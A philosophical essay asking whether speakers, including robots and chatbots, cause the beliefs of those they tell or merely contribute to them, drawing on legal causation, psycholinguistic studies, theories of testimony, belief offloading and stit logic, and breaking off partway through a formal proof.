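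Chockler and Halpern say that their definition of degree of responsibility ignores intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so it does not measure moral responsibility. They treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected given what he knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

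### Votes in an election

A more serious case for separating causing from contributing comes from private law. According to Western Law's *Stevens Lectures on Causation and Contribution* (2014), the Oxford law professor Robert Stevens explained in a public lecture how the two differ and what part each plays in legal responsibility. His examples included simultaneous shootings, river pollution and election results.

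In the election example, Mr B wins 11–0. On Stevens's view, to cause a result is to make the difference between its happening and not happening. No single voter did that, because Mr B would still have won 10–1 if any one of them had switched. Yet each voter plainly did something towards the victory that people who stayed at home did not. So each voter contributed to the result, but none caused it. If that is right, contributing is a real relation in its own right, and a person can contribute to an outcome without causing it.

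Wright rejects the distinction, holding that anything that contributes to a result is a cause of it. He explains this with the NESS test. Any six of the eleven votes were enough for a majority, and each of those six was necessary for that set to be enough. Every vote belongs to some such set, so every vote is a cause, whether or not it was decisive. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain the disagreement by arguing that people use causal language ambiguously, both in everyday speech and in law, which makes the basic factual question harder to identify. A voter who says "my vote didn't cause her victory" may mean only that his vote was not decisive, or that nobody should hold him responsible for what she does in office.

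The simultaneous shootings seem to favour Wright. If two people shoot a man at the same instant and either wound would have killed him, then on Stevens's view neither of them caused his death, which is hard to accept. Courts would hold both liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes liability as universal in English-speaking legal systems when two culpable acts were each sufficient for a harm. But Stevens can accept that both are liable. If contributing to a harm is a separate ground for liability, the courts may be right to hold the gunmen liable and wrong only to call this causation. He can also say that the two shots *together* caused the death. Similarly, on Halpern's 2015 definition, any six of the eleven voters jointly cause the 11–0 victory, and each voter is part of a cause.

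The evidence about ordinary usage is mixed. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Cause and Burn* support Stevens to some extent. In one, a Professor Smith takes a pen, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. How strongly people agreed that Smith caused the problem depended on whether they thought things would have gone differently if he had left the pen alone. Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, found evidence against identifying causation with the but-for test. The US Supreme Court had held that phrases such as "because of" and "results from" in statutes require but-for causation as a matter of plain English. Macleod asked a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service to apply such phrases to cases. Their answers contradicted the Court and were closer to standards it had rejected. The two findings are compatible, since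 people can care about whether something made a difference without requiring that it did before they call it a cause.

Even if Stevens wins this argument, it does not follow that people and machines only contribute to beliefs. When the robot is Ana's only source, its statement is like a winning vote in a 6–5 result, because without it she would not have believed that the pharmacy was shut. By Stevens's own standard, the robot caused the belief. His distinction would apply where many people say the same thing. If Ana hears a rumour from half the street, it seems right that no single gossip made her believe it.

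### When people say "caused", "enabled" and "affected"

Psychologists have asked when speakers choose "cause" over weaker words, and some of their theories come close to the contribution claim. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) reviews several. In a theory from Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling, "A causes B" describes a direct link with nothing else involved, while "A enables B" describes a case in which B needs both A and some further factor. When the robot speaks alone, Ana's belief needs both what it says and her trust, so on this theory the robot enabled her belief but did not cause it. In another theory, a cause is sufficient for its effect but need not be necessary, whereas something that merely allows an effect is necessary but not sufficient.

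Wolff (2007) draws the line differently, in terms of forces. In his theory, as Beller and Gerstenberg summarise it, the thing affected has a tendency of its own. Causing turns it towards a result it was not heading for, while enabling helps it towards one it was already heading for. Wolff concluded from the last two of his six experiments that this approach extends to social causation, in which people influence one another. On this theory, the robot caused Ana's belief if she had been assuming that the pharmacy was open, but only enabled it if she already half suspected that the pharmacy was shut. Her trust in the robot would not settle whether it caused or enabled the belief.

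All three theories imply that causing excludes enabling. Beller and Gerstenberg suspected that this was wrong, and that "caused" is simply the more specific word, as "all" is more specific than "some". They asked 53 people to rate the acceptability of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. "The dry weather enabled the wild fire, but it didn't cause it" and similar sentences averaged 4.75. Sentences in the reverse order, such as "The dry weather caused the wild fire, but it didn't enable it", averaged only 2.98, which suggests that people hear a contradiction in them. Denying that a cause "affected" the outcome did even worse, at 2.81. In a further study with 51 people, sentences of the form "it enabled the change, in fact it caused it" averaged 5.28. (The reverse order, which should have sounded redundant, scored a middling 4.18, so "enabled" probably has some meaning that this account misses.)

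If "contributed" behaves like "enabled" and "affected", then saying that the robot contributed to Ana's belief does not rule out that it caused the belief. A listener may well infer that it did not, because the speaker chose the weaker word, just as a listener who hears that some of the cups are full infers that some are empty. But the speaker can cancel the inference by saying "The robot contributed to her belief, in fact it caused it", which sounds normal. Beller and Gerstenberg did not test "contributed", so this is an extrapolation.

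They then tested which words people choose. Sixty-two people watched 30 short animations in which ball B went through a gate, and chose whether ball A had "caused" this, "enabled" it, "affected" it or "made no difference". People strongly favoured "caused" when A struck a stationary B and sent it through, and favoured "enabled" when A knocked a box out of B's way. In the theory that best fitted their choices, "caused" is true if A changed the details of how B went through and was either necessary for the result or sufficient for it once rival causes were removed. The full model also assumes that speakers prefer the most informative true word. Its predictions correlated with the responses at 0.90, compared with 0.75 without that assumption.

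Two of the animations are relevant to Ana. In one, A and another ball hit B at the same moment and drove it through the gate. People were split among "affected", "enabled" and "caused", and "affected" was the most popular. Beller and Gerstenberg's explanation is that "A caused it" can mean that A was *a* cause or that A was *the* cause, and the second reading leaves out the other ball's contribution. In the other animation, A sat still and B bounced off it through the gate. Fewer people said "caused" than when A was moving, although the collision made the same difference to the result. The experiment can't show whether this carries over from balls to conversation. If it does, people should be more willing to say that the robot caused the belief than that Ana's trust did, because her trust was there all along and the statement was what changed.

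Conventions about wording may also help explain why "the robot caused Ana to believe that the pharmacy was shut" sounds stronger than it is. Beller and Gerstenberg recount an example from the philosopher Jerrold Katz, in which a gunsmith botches the repair of a sheriff's gun and an outlaw then shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die, but the outlaw killed him. When a language has a plain verb like "kill", a speaker who says "caused to die" instead suggests that something unusual happened. English has plain verbs, such as "convince" and "persuade", for producing beliefs in ordinary ways, so saying that the robot "caused Ana to believe" something suggests an unusual method, such as hypnosis or surgery. Denying that the robot caused her belief can then sound right, even though the robot did convince her.

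### No speaker is the only cause

The argument from insufficiency establishes that the robot was not the only cause of Ana's belief. Her trust was also a cause, as was everything else in the sufficient set. Speakers do "only contribute" to beliefs if that means they are never the sole cause, and people who talk as if a chatbot could put beliefs directly into its users overlook this. But the same is true of matches and viruses, and we do not usually conclude that they cause nothing.

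A supporter of the contribution claim still has to find some difference between Ana's trust and the oxygen around the match. An obvious candidate is that Ana can consider whether the robot has given her a good reason to believe it, an ability that oxygen lacks. This difference may matter a great deal, but it concerns *how* a statement produces a belief. The fact that a statement needs other conditions, such as trust, to produce a belief does not show that the difference matters.

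## Is giving someone a reason a way of causing a belief?

According to the argument from reasons, a speaker who gives a hearer a reason helps to justify her belief, which is different from causing it. If a robot gives Ana a reason to believe that the pharmacy is shut, she can judge whether the reason is a good one. When frost causes a pipe to burst, nobody asks whether the frost justified it.

Justifying a belief is certainly different from causing it. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She ignores the evidence and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. The coin toss causes her belief, but only the evidence would justify it. However, the argument from reasons needs the stronger premise that nothing can both justify a belief and cause it.

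### Grice's three intentions

One sentence by the philosopher Paul Grice can seem to supply that premise. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what it is for a person to mean something by an utterance, as opposed to the way spots mean measles. He first rejected a causal answer, which he attributed to C. L. Stevenson. On that answer, a sign has meaning if, because of long conditioning, it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in the speaker. Grice pointed out that people who expect to go to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and that people who see them do it tend to conclude that they are going to a dance. Yet putting on a tail coat does not mean, in the way a sentence does, that one is going to a dance. He also objected that the theory covers only what a sign means in general, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion.

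This is a case against a causal theory of *meaning*. Grice did not deny that utterances produce beliefs, and his own account takes for granted that speakers try to produce them. Applied to a nurse who tells Ana that the pharmacy is shut, it requires three intentions:

1. The nurse intends to produce in Ana the belief that the pharmacy is shut.
2. She intends Ana to recognise that intention.
3. She intends Ana's recognition of it to play a part in producing the belief.

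Grice added the last intention because of cases like this one. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X will suspect his wife whatever he thinks the other person's purpose is, and would have suspected her if he had found the photograph lying about. If the person draws the scene instead, the effect on Mr X depends greatly on whether he takes the drawing as an attempt to inform him or as a doodle. Grice held that the drawing, unlike the photograph, means something in the relevant sense.

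Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. The grunter has all three intentions, with a blush in place of a belief, but Grice does not think the grunt means anything. He concludes that the intended effect must in some sense be within the audience's control (whether belief is under anyone's control is a separate question), or that recognising the intention must be "for the audience a reason and not merely a cause".

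Because of the word "merely", the sentence cannot serve as a premise for the argument from reasons. Recognition is only a cause for the blushing man, while for Ana it is also a reason, but nothing in the sentence suggests that it has stopped being a cause. Two pages earlier, Grice had described a deliberate frown as having a "belief-producing tendency", which it loses if nobody recognises the intention behind it.

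### Giving one's word

A theory of testimony is a more promising source for the argument. In philosophy, testimony means any telling that can serve as a source of belief, in or out of court. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops Grice's idea into what is now called the assurance view. On this view, a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which makes her words a reason to believe it. Moran holds that this reason is essentially different in kind from ordinary evidence.

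Moran illustrates the difference with the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer discovers that one of his pictures seems to show a corpse in the bushes. As Petroff recounts in *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, Moran says the photograph is evidence whatever the photographer believed or intended when he took it. If the photographer had drawn a sketch for a friend instead, the friend would have to rely on the photographer himself. Moran also argues that speech would make peculiar evidence. If we learn that somebody left a fingerprint on a glass to make us believe something, we stop trusting the fingerprint. Speakers always choose their words to affect what we believe, so if speech were evidence, it would look like "doctored evidence". But hearers don't normally treat what they're told as doctored.

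The review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how assurance is supposed to work. The nurse gives Ana a right to complain if the pharmacy turns out to be open. Ana can assume that the nurse would not have exposed herself to complaint without good grounds for what she said, so Ana gains a reason to believe it. Someone who overhears them has no right to complain but, on Moran's view, gets the same reason, because he too can see what the nurse has taken on. The reviewer is not persuaded by the point about doctored evidence. Learning that someone deliberately arranged a piece of evidence discredits it if we suspect a frame-up, but not if we think the person arranged it for our benefit. For example, if a woman leaves her umbrella in the hall so that her flatmate will know she is home, the umbrella is still good evidence that she is there.

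A more basic objection is that giving one's word may be the wrong sort of thing to support a belief. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, accepts that an assurance can give the hearer a practical reason to trust the speaker. He denies that it is enough to give her an *epistemic* reason, one that helps to justify believing what the speaker said. Suppose the nurse has no idea when the pharmacy closes, but solemnly gives Ana her word that it is shut. Ana would have every right to complain if it turned out to be open, but that right does not make the pharmacy any more likely to be shut.

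As Schmitt reads him, Moran answers that assurance creates a reason, and that other facts, such as whether the nurse is sincere and has taken proper care over her belief, determine whether the reason is a good one. Schmitt thinks this weakens the comparison with promising that the view relies on. A careless promise still binds the person who made it and gives the other person a good reason to rely on it, whereas a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Jennifer Lackey makes the related point that once a defender of the view also requires the speaker to be reliable, it is hard to see what the assurance still adds to the justification.

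Even if Moran is right, the assurance view explains how Ana comes to have a reason and leaves open whether the nurse's words caused her to believe. A supporter of the contribution claim might reply that giving a reason is like making a promise. Promising to weed a garden creates an obligation, and it would be strange to say that the promise physically produces it. But Ana could have the nurse's assurance and shrug it off, so if she does believe, something further has happened, which the nurse's words may have caused. The argument from reasons needs a contrast between reasons and causes, and Moran's contrast between assurance and evidence is between two kinds of reason.

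### The reason for which someone believes

The standard argument that reasons can be causes goes back to a 1963 paper on action by Donald Davidson. A person may have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. Suppose a man knows that his aunt is ill, but visits her only because he hopes she will lend him money. Both considerations favoured the visit, so saying that he went because of the loan adds something to the fact that the loan favoured going. Davidson argued that the best account of what it adds is that the hope of a loan caused the visit and the illness did not.

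The same gap exists for belief, as the juror shows. Turri also describes a butcher who can judge the weight of a piece of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. He looks at a slab on the scale, sees that the reading is 25 pounds, and judges by eye that the slab weighs 25 pounds, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Something must make that one his reason rather than the other.

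Turri argues that a person's reasons for a belief are causes of it. If we learned that some testimony had made no difference to whether a juror believed in the defendant's guilt, or how strongly, we would conclude that it was not her reason. So a person's reasons make a difference to her belief, as causes do. Turri looks for a theory that could explain this without causation and does not find one. One theory says that a person's reasons are whatever she judges to be good evidence. But an exhausted man might judge two facts to be good evidence for life on other planets and be moved by only one of them. Marshall Swain's theory counts both what caused the belief and anything that would easily enough have caused it. Turri compares this to crediting a baseball team's victory to a pitcher who stayed in the clubhouse, because he would have won the game if they had needed him.

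Turri requires only that the reason be "a cause, or part of the cause" of the belief, so people can believe one thing for several reasons. A statement that depends on the hearer's trust can easily meet this standard.

Not everyone accepts that a reason must be a cause. In a 1971 example by Keith Lehrer, a lawyer becomes convinced by tarot cards that his client is innocent. He later works out an argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but because of his feelings about the case, only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent because of the argument, even though the argument does not cause his belief. Turri thinks the lawyer clearly does not know this, but admits that he has not found a way to show it without assuming what he wants to prove. Even if Lehrer is right, his example shows only that a reason can support someone's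 belief without causing it. Defending the argument from reasons would require showing that reasons never cause beliefs, even in the ordinary case where Ana hears that the pharmacy is shut and at once believes it.

There is also disagreement about what a reason is, but on either view giving someone a reason can cause a belief. According to *Reasons and the Ambiguity of 'Belief'*, the dominant view is that the reasons for which people act are mental states, such as believing that it is raining. The alternative is that the reason is *what* the person believes, namely that it is raining. If we extend the alternative to belief, Ana's reason is that the robot said the pharmacy was shut, and one may doubt whether what a "that"-clause expresses can cause anything. But the robot's speaking and Ana's hearing it are events, which happened at a certain time and changed what she went on to believe. Someone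 who refuses to call reasons causes can therefore still agree that giving Ana a reason caused her belief.

### Causing a belief in the wrong way

A cause of a belief need not be a reason for which someone holds it, even if every such reason is a cause. Suppose the robot loudly announces that the pharmacy is shut. Ana jumps at the noise and spills her tea without taking in the words. She goes to the window for a cloth, looks out, and sees the pharmacy's shutters down. Without the announcement, she would not have come to believe that the pharmacy was shut. But she believes it because of the shutters, and what the robot said is no part of her reason.

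Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The cause and effect are the ones a theory requires, but the cause produces the effect in the wrong way. Moran's reviewer gives a more conversational example. If a man says in a strong Scottish accent that he is Scottish, a hearer may believe it because of the accent. He has caused her to believe what he said, but she is not believing *him*.

Requiring the cause to be close to the effect does not help. Turri imagines a man called Wilt whose brain malfunctions, so that his belief that his lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, but the wilted lettuce is still not his reason for expecting them to win that many.

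Turri proposes that a reason causes a belief in the right way when its doing so *manifests* one of the person's cognitive traits, meaning her habits of forming beliefs in certain circumstances. In his example, someone puts a cup of water in a microwave oven and presses start, and the microwaves boil the water. In a second case, pressing start causes a wire in the control circuit to catch fire, and the fire boils the water. The water boils because of what the oven did in both cases, but the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water only in the first. Turri does not define "manifest" further. He thinks we understand it well enough from everyday cases, and it does distinguish these two correctly.

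One cognitive trait on his list is the habit of trusting what others say. When Ana takes the robot at its word, its statement causes her belief through this habit. The habit plays no role when she jumps and spills her tea. Wilt's malfunction does not manifest any of his habits, and neither would an operation that implanted a belief in someone's brain.

Giving someone a reason is one way of causing her to believe something, and it differs from other ways in that her belief manifests something in her. Chrysippus made a similar point when he said that a push starts a roller moving, but the roller rolls by its own nature. A supporter of the contribution claim could say that Turri's account agrees with him, since this is true of Ana's belief and Turri connects manifestation with who deserves the credit for a result. But a person who presses start on a microwave oven causes the water to boil, even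 though the boiling manifests the oven's power and not his.

### Can a machine give its word?

On the assurance view, unlike in the discussion so far, it matters whether the speaker is a nurse or a robot. The nurse can take responsibility for what she says, and Ana can reproach her if it is false. If the robot cannot take responsibility, it gives Ana only evidence, much as a thermometer or a photograph does.

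That would be a problem for anyone who bases the contribution claim on assurance, because the claim covers both humans and machines. If speakers avoid causing beliefs only because they give their word, then machines that cannot give their word do cause beliefs, and the claim is false for them.

Still, the machine's influence would probably be no more causal than the nurse's. A thermometer that reads 39 degrees gives a parent an excellent reason to believe her child has a fever. If giving someone a reason for a belief ruled out causing it, the thermometer would not cause the parent's belief either, even though it has no intentions and takes no responsibility.

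Philosophers disagree about whether machines can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual answer that they cannot: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a hearer can trust and who could betray that trust. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers who learn an announcement is recorded still have their basis for believing it. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program rather than the computer.

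Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a newer argument for the same side. When assertion works as it should, the speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer, which is a form of respect that the hearer ought to return. Almotahari argues that because we owe language models no such respect, they cannot show it to us and so cannot assert anything, though they may still pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do. A reader who is unsure whether we owe these systems anything will also be unsure of this conclusion. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a testifier, because no speaker takes responsibility in the exchange.

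The other side focuses on hearers. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Boaz Miller asking why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from both in the same way. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions: the output must state something that can be true or false, no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it must strike the hearer as similar to a human's. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) supports part of this case by arguing that chatbots' words have meaning even if chatbots have no minds or intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, considers modelling AI systems as if they were testifiers.

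Much of this is a dispute about a word, and Almotahari concedes that the narrow use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology. The substantive question is whether anyone is responsible for what the machine tells people. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) suggests replacing a speaker's assurance with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can challenge. On serious matters, such as whether a minister is corrupt, a chatbot should say yes or no only with such a certificate, and should otherwise answer "Undetermined". A certificate would give Ana better grounds for belief, but neither the certificate nor deciding whether the robot's statement was testimony would change whether the statement caused her belief.

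### Belief offloading

Recent work on chatbots describes their influence in openly causal terms. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. For offloading onto an AI system they set three conditions:

- **Uptake.** The person comes to believe something in virtue of the system's output, which is a "non-trivial causal factor" in her adopting the belief.
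- **Formation.** She goes on to endorse the belief, reason with it or act on it.
- **Integration.** Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the original output after the conversation has ended.

They present all the conditions as necessary, but add that offloading comes in degrees and that earlier stages may already qualify. Ana's belief about the pharmacy meets the causal requirement, and she acts on it by staying at home, but it would hardly last beyond the next morning. If the robot had told her that the pharmacy was badly run, and she had gone elsewhere for months, her case would be much closer to the kind they mean.

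A "non-trivial causal factor" is a contributing cause, so the system need not be the only cause or the main one. The system can meet this condition even if the user feels that she made up her own mind, because the condition concerns where her belief came from, not whether she recognizes that source.

Guingrich and colleagues say this differs from human testimony because the system generates or frames a claim the user would not have reached independently, while a human testifier passes on a belief. This overstates the difference, because a doctor who works out a diagnosis and tells the patient has also generated a claim the patient would not have reached alone.

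They leave open how to separate causal influence from giving reasons when a system shapes beliefs without taking part in the practice of justifying them. Their categories suggest that the two often occur together. In their "assisted offloading", the system offers reasons and comparisons, which the user questions and refines before forming a belief. In "automated offloading", the user accepts a settled conclusion at face value. Both kinds satisfy the causal condition. In one of their examples, a user asks for help in wording a complaint to a partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner does not respect them, and starts an argument. The chatbot's remark gave the user a reason for that belief, perhaps a poor one, and also helped cause it.

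## Does the hearer's freedom to disbelieve break the causal link?

According to the argument from freedom, Ana's act of acceptance comes between the robot's words and her belief. The argument assumes that when a second person freely brings about a result, whoever acted earlier did not cause it, and that accepting what one hears is a free act of this kind.

### Intervening acts

The assumption about free acts has a respectable source in legal theory. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked why we call only some of the conditions of an event its causes. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a waiter lays a knife on a table and somebody uses it in a stabbing. The stabbing would not have happened without the waiter, but nobody would say he caused it. Hart and Honoré argue that we generally stop tracing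 consequences at another person's voluntary act. If someone drops a match and a breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire, but if a stranger poured petrol on flames that would have died out, the stranger caused it.

Lawyers call the stranger's act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. An act must be fully voluntary to count as one, which excludes acts done under duress, without a fair choice, or without the relevant knowledge.

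Under the knowledge condition, whether the robot caused Ana's belief would depend on whether the pharmacy was open, even though the robot said the same thing and Ana reasoned the same way in both cases. If the pharmacy was open, she accepted the robot's word without knowing the most important fact, so her acceptance was not fully voluntary and the robot still counts as the cause. If it was shut, she was not ignorant of anything important, and her acceptance may break the causal link. The condition therefore makes little sense as an account of how she came to believe something, but more sense as a rule for deciding who should answer for a harm.

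Defenders of the principle have mostly understood it in the second way. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams held a strict version, on which only the last person to act freely, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. But as *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) points out, Williams denied that this was "a scientific theory about the universe" and accepted that researchers can study the causal influences on what people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré defends the principle by arguing that people would lose their sense of identity if they had to share every success and failure with everyone who made it possible. A student who passes an examination, for example, would have to share the achievement with her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid her grant.

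The student can fairly be given the credit for passing even if her teachers had a part in causing her to believe what she wrote in the examination.

### Inducing someone by giving reasons

Hart and Honoré also made an exception that covers most conversations. When one person bribes, advises or persuades another to do something, we do not stop tracing consequences at the second person's act, even if it was quite voluntary. We say that the first person induced or procured it. If another diner had talked the attacker into the stabbing, the attacker would have acted just as freely, but the diner would be much more closely connected with the stabbing than the waiter was.

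Hart and Honoré put these cases in a separate category, "interpersonal transactions", where one person's words or deeds become part of another's reasons. Ana's case clearly belongs there, because the robot gave her a reason to believe that the pharmacy was shut, and she believed it for that reason. So even if she accepted the claim freely, on Hart and Honoré's theory her acceptance does not break the causal link between what the robot told her and her belief.

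A supporter of the contribution claim could reply that inducing needs its own category because it is not the same as causing. Honoré's encyclopedia entry gives this reply some support, but not enough. He lists many ways people influence one another, including advising, encouraging, helping, coercing, deceiving and misinforming. We would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person caused her to act as she did. He thinks we would not say this in other cases, although the relationship is still similar to a causal one. He also notes that advice can contribute to a decision even if we cannot show that the person would have decided differently without it.

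This last remark comes close to the contribution claim, but it concerns people who have several reasons and might have reached the same decision anyway. Ana had only one reason to think the pharmacy was shut. Honoré also classes deceit, the kind of influence people most want to complain about, as causal.

### Can someone cause a voluntary act?

Du Bois-Pedain traces the intervening act principle to the view in the philosophy of action that either a person's own will or somebody else's controls what he does, but not both. On this view, we have to choose between the two people when we look for the cause of the act.

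The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this choice. He saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act, and compared it to pulling a trigger, which can be easy or hard to pull. A man who flies into a rage at a mild remark does so mainly because of what he is like, and we hesitate to blame the rage on whoever made the remark. When months of cruelty finally make a very patient person lose her temper, the outburst is partly the tormentor's doing, even though she could have kept quiet. Feinberg also proposed that the more we would expect a reaction, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary.

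These two ideas seem to conflict in Ana's case. One short sentence convinced her, so the trigger was easy and her belief looks like her own doing. But we would also expect her to trust a familiar source about opening hours. I think the second consideration matters more, because almost everybody shares the readiness to trust that made the trigger easy, so we learn little about Ana in particular from it. Du Bois-Pedain adds that an easy trigger does not excuse someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness. A swindler who picks out the most trusting resident of a care home cannot use her trustfulness as an excuse.

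Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, gives a further reason to doubt the contrast between what Ana did and what the robot caused. Hart and Honoré distinguished simple cases of doing, such as bending or breaking an object, from cases that we describe in causal language, such as causing a fire by carelessness. Steward argues that doing something is itself a way of causing something. If Rupert wakes Rachel, for example, he causes her to wake up. The simple cases differ in that they are hard to interfere with. To stop a man from bending a bar, we have to stop the man, but if he is trying to start a fire, we can throw water on the flames instead.

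Convincing someone is more like starting a fire. Ana's neighbour could prevent her belief without touching the robot, by telling her about the customers he saw. Operating on her brain would be more like bending the bar. The difference is important, but on Steward's account both are cases of causing.

Steward also argues that a cause need not always fit a general pattern. This matters because people respond so differently to what they hear that a speaker's influence might seem too irregular to be causal. Steward borrows an example from Sterling Lamprecht, who imagines hearing a knock at his door at night. Learning that blows on wood regularly produce sounds would not satisfy him, because he wants to know who is knocking. "Who told you that?" is a similar question, and Ana can answer it correctly even if the robot never convinces anyone again.

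### Can Ana decide what to believe?

So far we have assumed that Ana's acceptance was a free act. Doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can decide what to believe, would support this assumption, but it is not popular.

Suppose that Ana has heard the robot, trusts it, and has no other information. She tries to believe that the pharmacy is open. She can say the words, imagine the lights on, or put on her coat and set off. But none of this is believing it, and she can't believe it just by deciding to, the way she can raise her arm. William Alston, who gave the best-known case against doxastic voluntarism in a 1988 paper, asked his readers whether they could start believing that the United States was still a British colony if they were offered an enormous sum of money. Most people find that they can't. Alston thought that believing at will was a power human beings happen to lack, not a contradiction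 in terms.

Alston considered some of the possible objections to his conclusion. Ana could choose to telephone the pharmacy, but she would then believe whatever the person who answered told her, so she would be choosing whether to inquire, not which answer to believe. She could also try to change her beliefs gradually, for example by avoiding the robot and spending time with people who distrust it. At best this would influence what she believes after weeks or months, but she formed her belief about the pharmacy in a second or two.

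The voluntarist's best cases are those in which the evidence is balanced. A military commander who does not know where the enemy is may have to settle on one possibility and give his orders. Alston argued that the commander adopts a working assumption, which need not be a belief. Other philosophers, including Carl Ginet, think people in such positions sometimes do decide to believe. Even if Ginet is right, Ana was not in that position. Nothing she knew counted against what the robot told her, and she had no decision to make.

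Ana did not choose her belief, but it did not simply happen to her the way a sneeze does. Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Boyle have defended positions between these extremes. According to Hieronymi, to believe something is to have settled for oneself the question of whether it is true. We can therefore ask Ana *why* she thinks the pharmacy is shut and expect an answer that bears on whether it is. We can't ask her for that kind of reason for a sneeze. She is answerable for her belief although she did not choose it, and she could not have formed it for the sake of a reward, because a reward does not bear on the question. Boyle goes further and argues that believing is itself an exercise of reason. On his view, Ana is active in believing for as long as she believes, rather than first performing an act of judging that then leaves a belief behind in her.

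This is probably the most attractive account for a supporter of the contribution claim, because it explains why Ana's belief is hers. But it does not supply an intervening act. The stranger with the petrol acted after the match fell and before the forest burned. If Boyle is right, Ana's activity consists in the believing itself, so it is part of what the robot's statement brought about rather than a step between the statement and her belief.

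The argument from freedom therefore faces a dilemma. If Ana did not choose her belief, no free act came between the robot's words and her belief. If she did choose it, the argument also applies whenever one person persuades another to *act*. Suppose the robot tells Ana to take a second tablet, and she takes it. She could have refused, and swallowing a tablet is much more clearly a free act than believing something is. By the same reasoning, the robot only contributed to her taking it. People who give orders, offer bribes or make threats would likewise never cause others to do anything they could have refused to do.

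Some philosophers might accept this, because they think no outside cause can produce a free act. That position is consistent, but it is a general theory of free will and has no special connection with belief. Alternatively, a supporter could appeal to Hieronymi and say that any exercise of a person's judgement breaks the link, whether or not that person chooses the outcome. But that is no longer the principle Hart and Honoré defended. It is much closer to the argument from reasons, and it faces the same objection, that a person's reasons for a belief can also be among its causes.

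### The logic of "seeing to it that"

Formal logic supports the argument from freedom better than the legal principle does. Logicians use stit logic, named for the phrase "sees to it that", to study what agents can guarantee by their choices. In its best-known versions, one can prove that an agent can never see to it that another agent sees to something, except in a trivial sense.

At any moment, events might unfold in several ways, and logicians call each complete course of events a *history*. By choosing, an agent rules out some histories and leaves others open. The theorem needs only two operators, both of which are still in use in work such as *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026):

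- $\Box p$: it is settled that $p$, because $p$ is true on every history that passes through the present moment.
- $[i]\,p$: agent $i$ sees to it that $p$, because $p$ is true on every history that $i$'s present choice leaves open.

Stit logic also assumes that agents are *independent*, meaning that any choice open to one agent at a given moment can occur together with any choice open to another. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) illustrates this with a grid, an image it credits to John von Neumann. One agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and every cell contains a possible outcome.

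For two different agents $i$ and $j$, it follows that:

$[i][j]\,p \leftrightarrow \Box p$

Agent $i$ sees to it that $j$ sees to it that $p$ if and only if $p$ is already settled. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, use this equivalence to show that a logic with two or more agents needs no separate symbol for "settled".

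To see why it holds, let $p$ be "Ana believes that the pharmacy is shut", and suppose that she chooses whether to believe it. The robot picks the row and Ana picks the column. If the robot sees to it that Ana sees to it that $p$, then in every cell of the robot's row, Ana's column guarantees $p$. The robot's row crosses every column, so every column guarantees $p$. That makes $p$ true in every cell of the grid, which means Ana would believe the pharmacy is shut whatever either of them did. Conversely, if $p$ is true in every cell, then it is true whichever row and column they pick.

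In the symbolic version of the proof, $\Diamond q$ means that $q$ is true on at least one history, and $\langle i\rangle\, q$ means that $i$'s choice leaves open at least one history on which $q$ is true.

1. $\Diamond\neg p \rightarrow \langle i\rangle\langle j\rangle \neg p$. This follows from independence: if $p$ is false on some history, $i$'s present choice can occur together with the choice that $j$ makes on that history.
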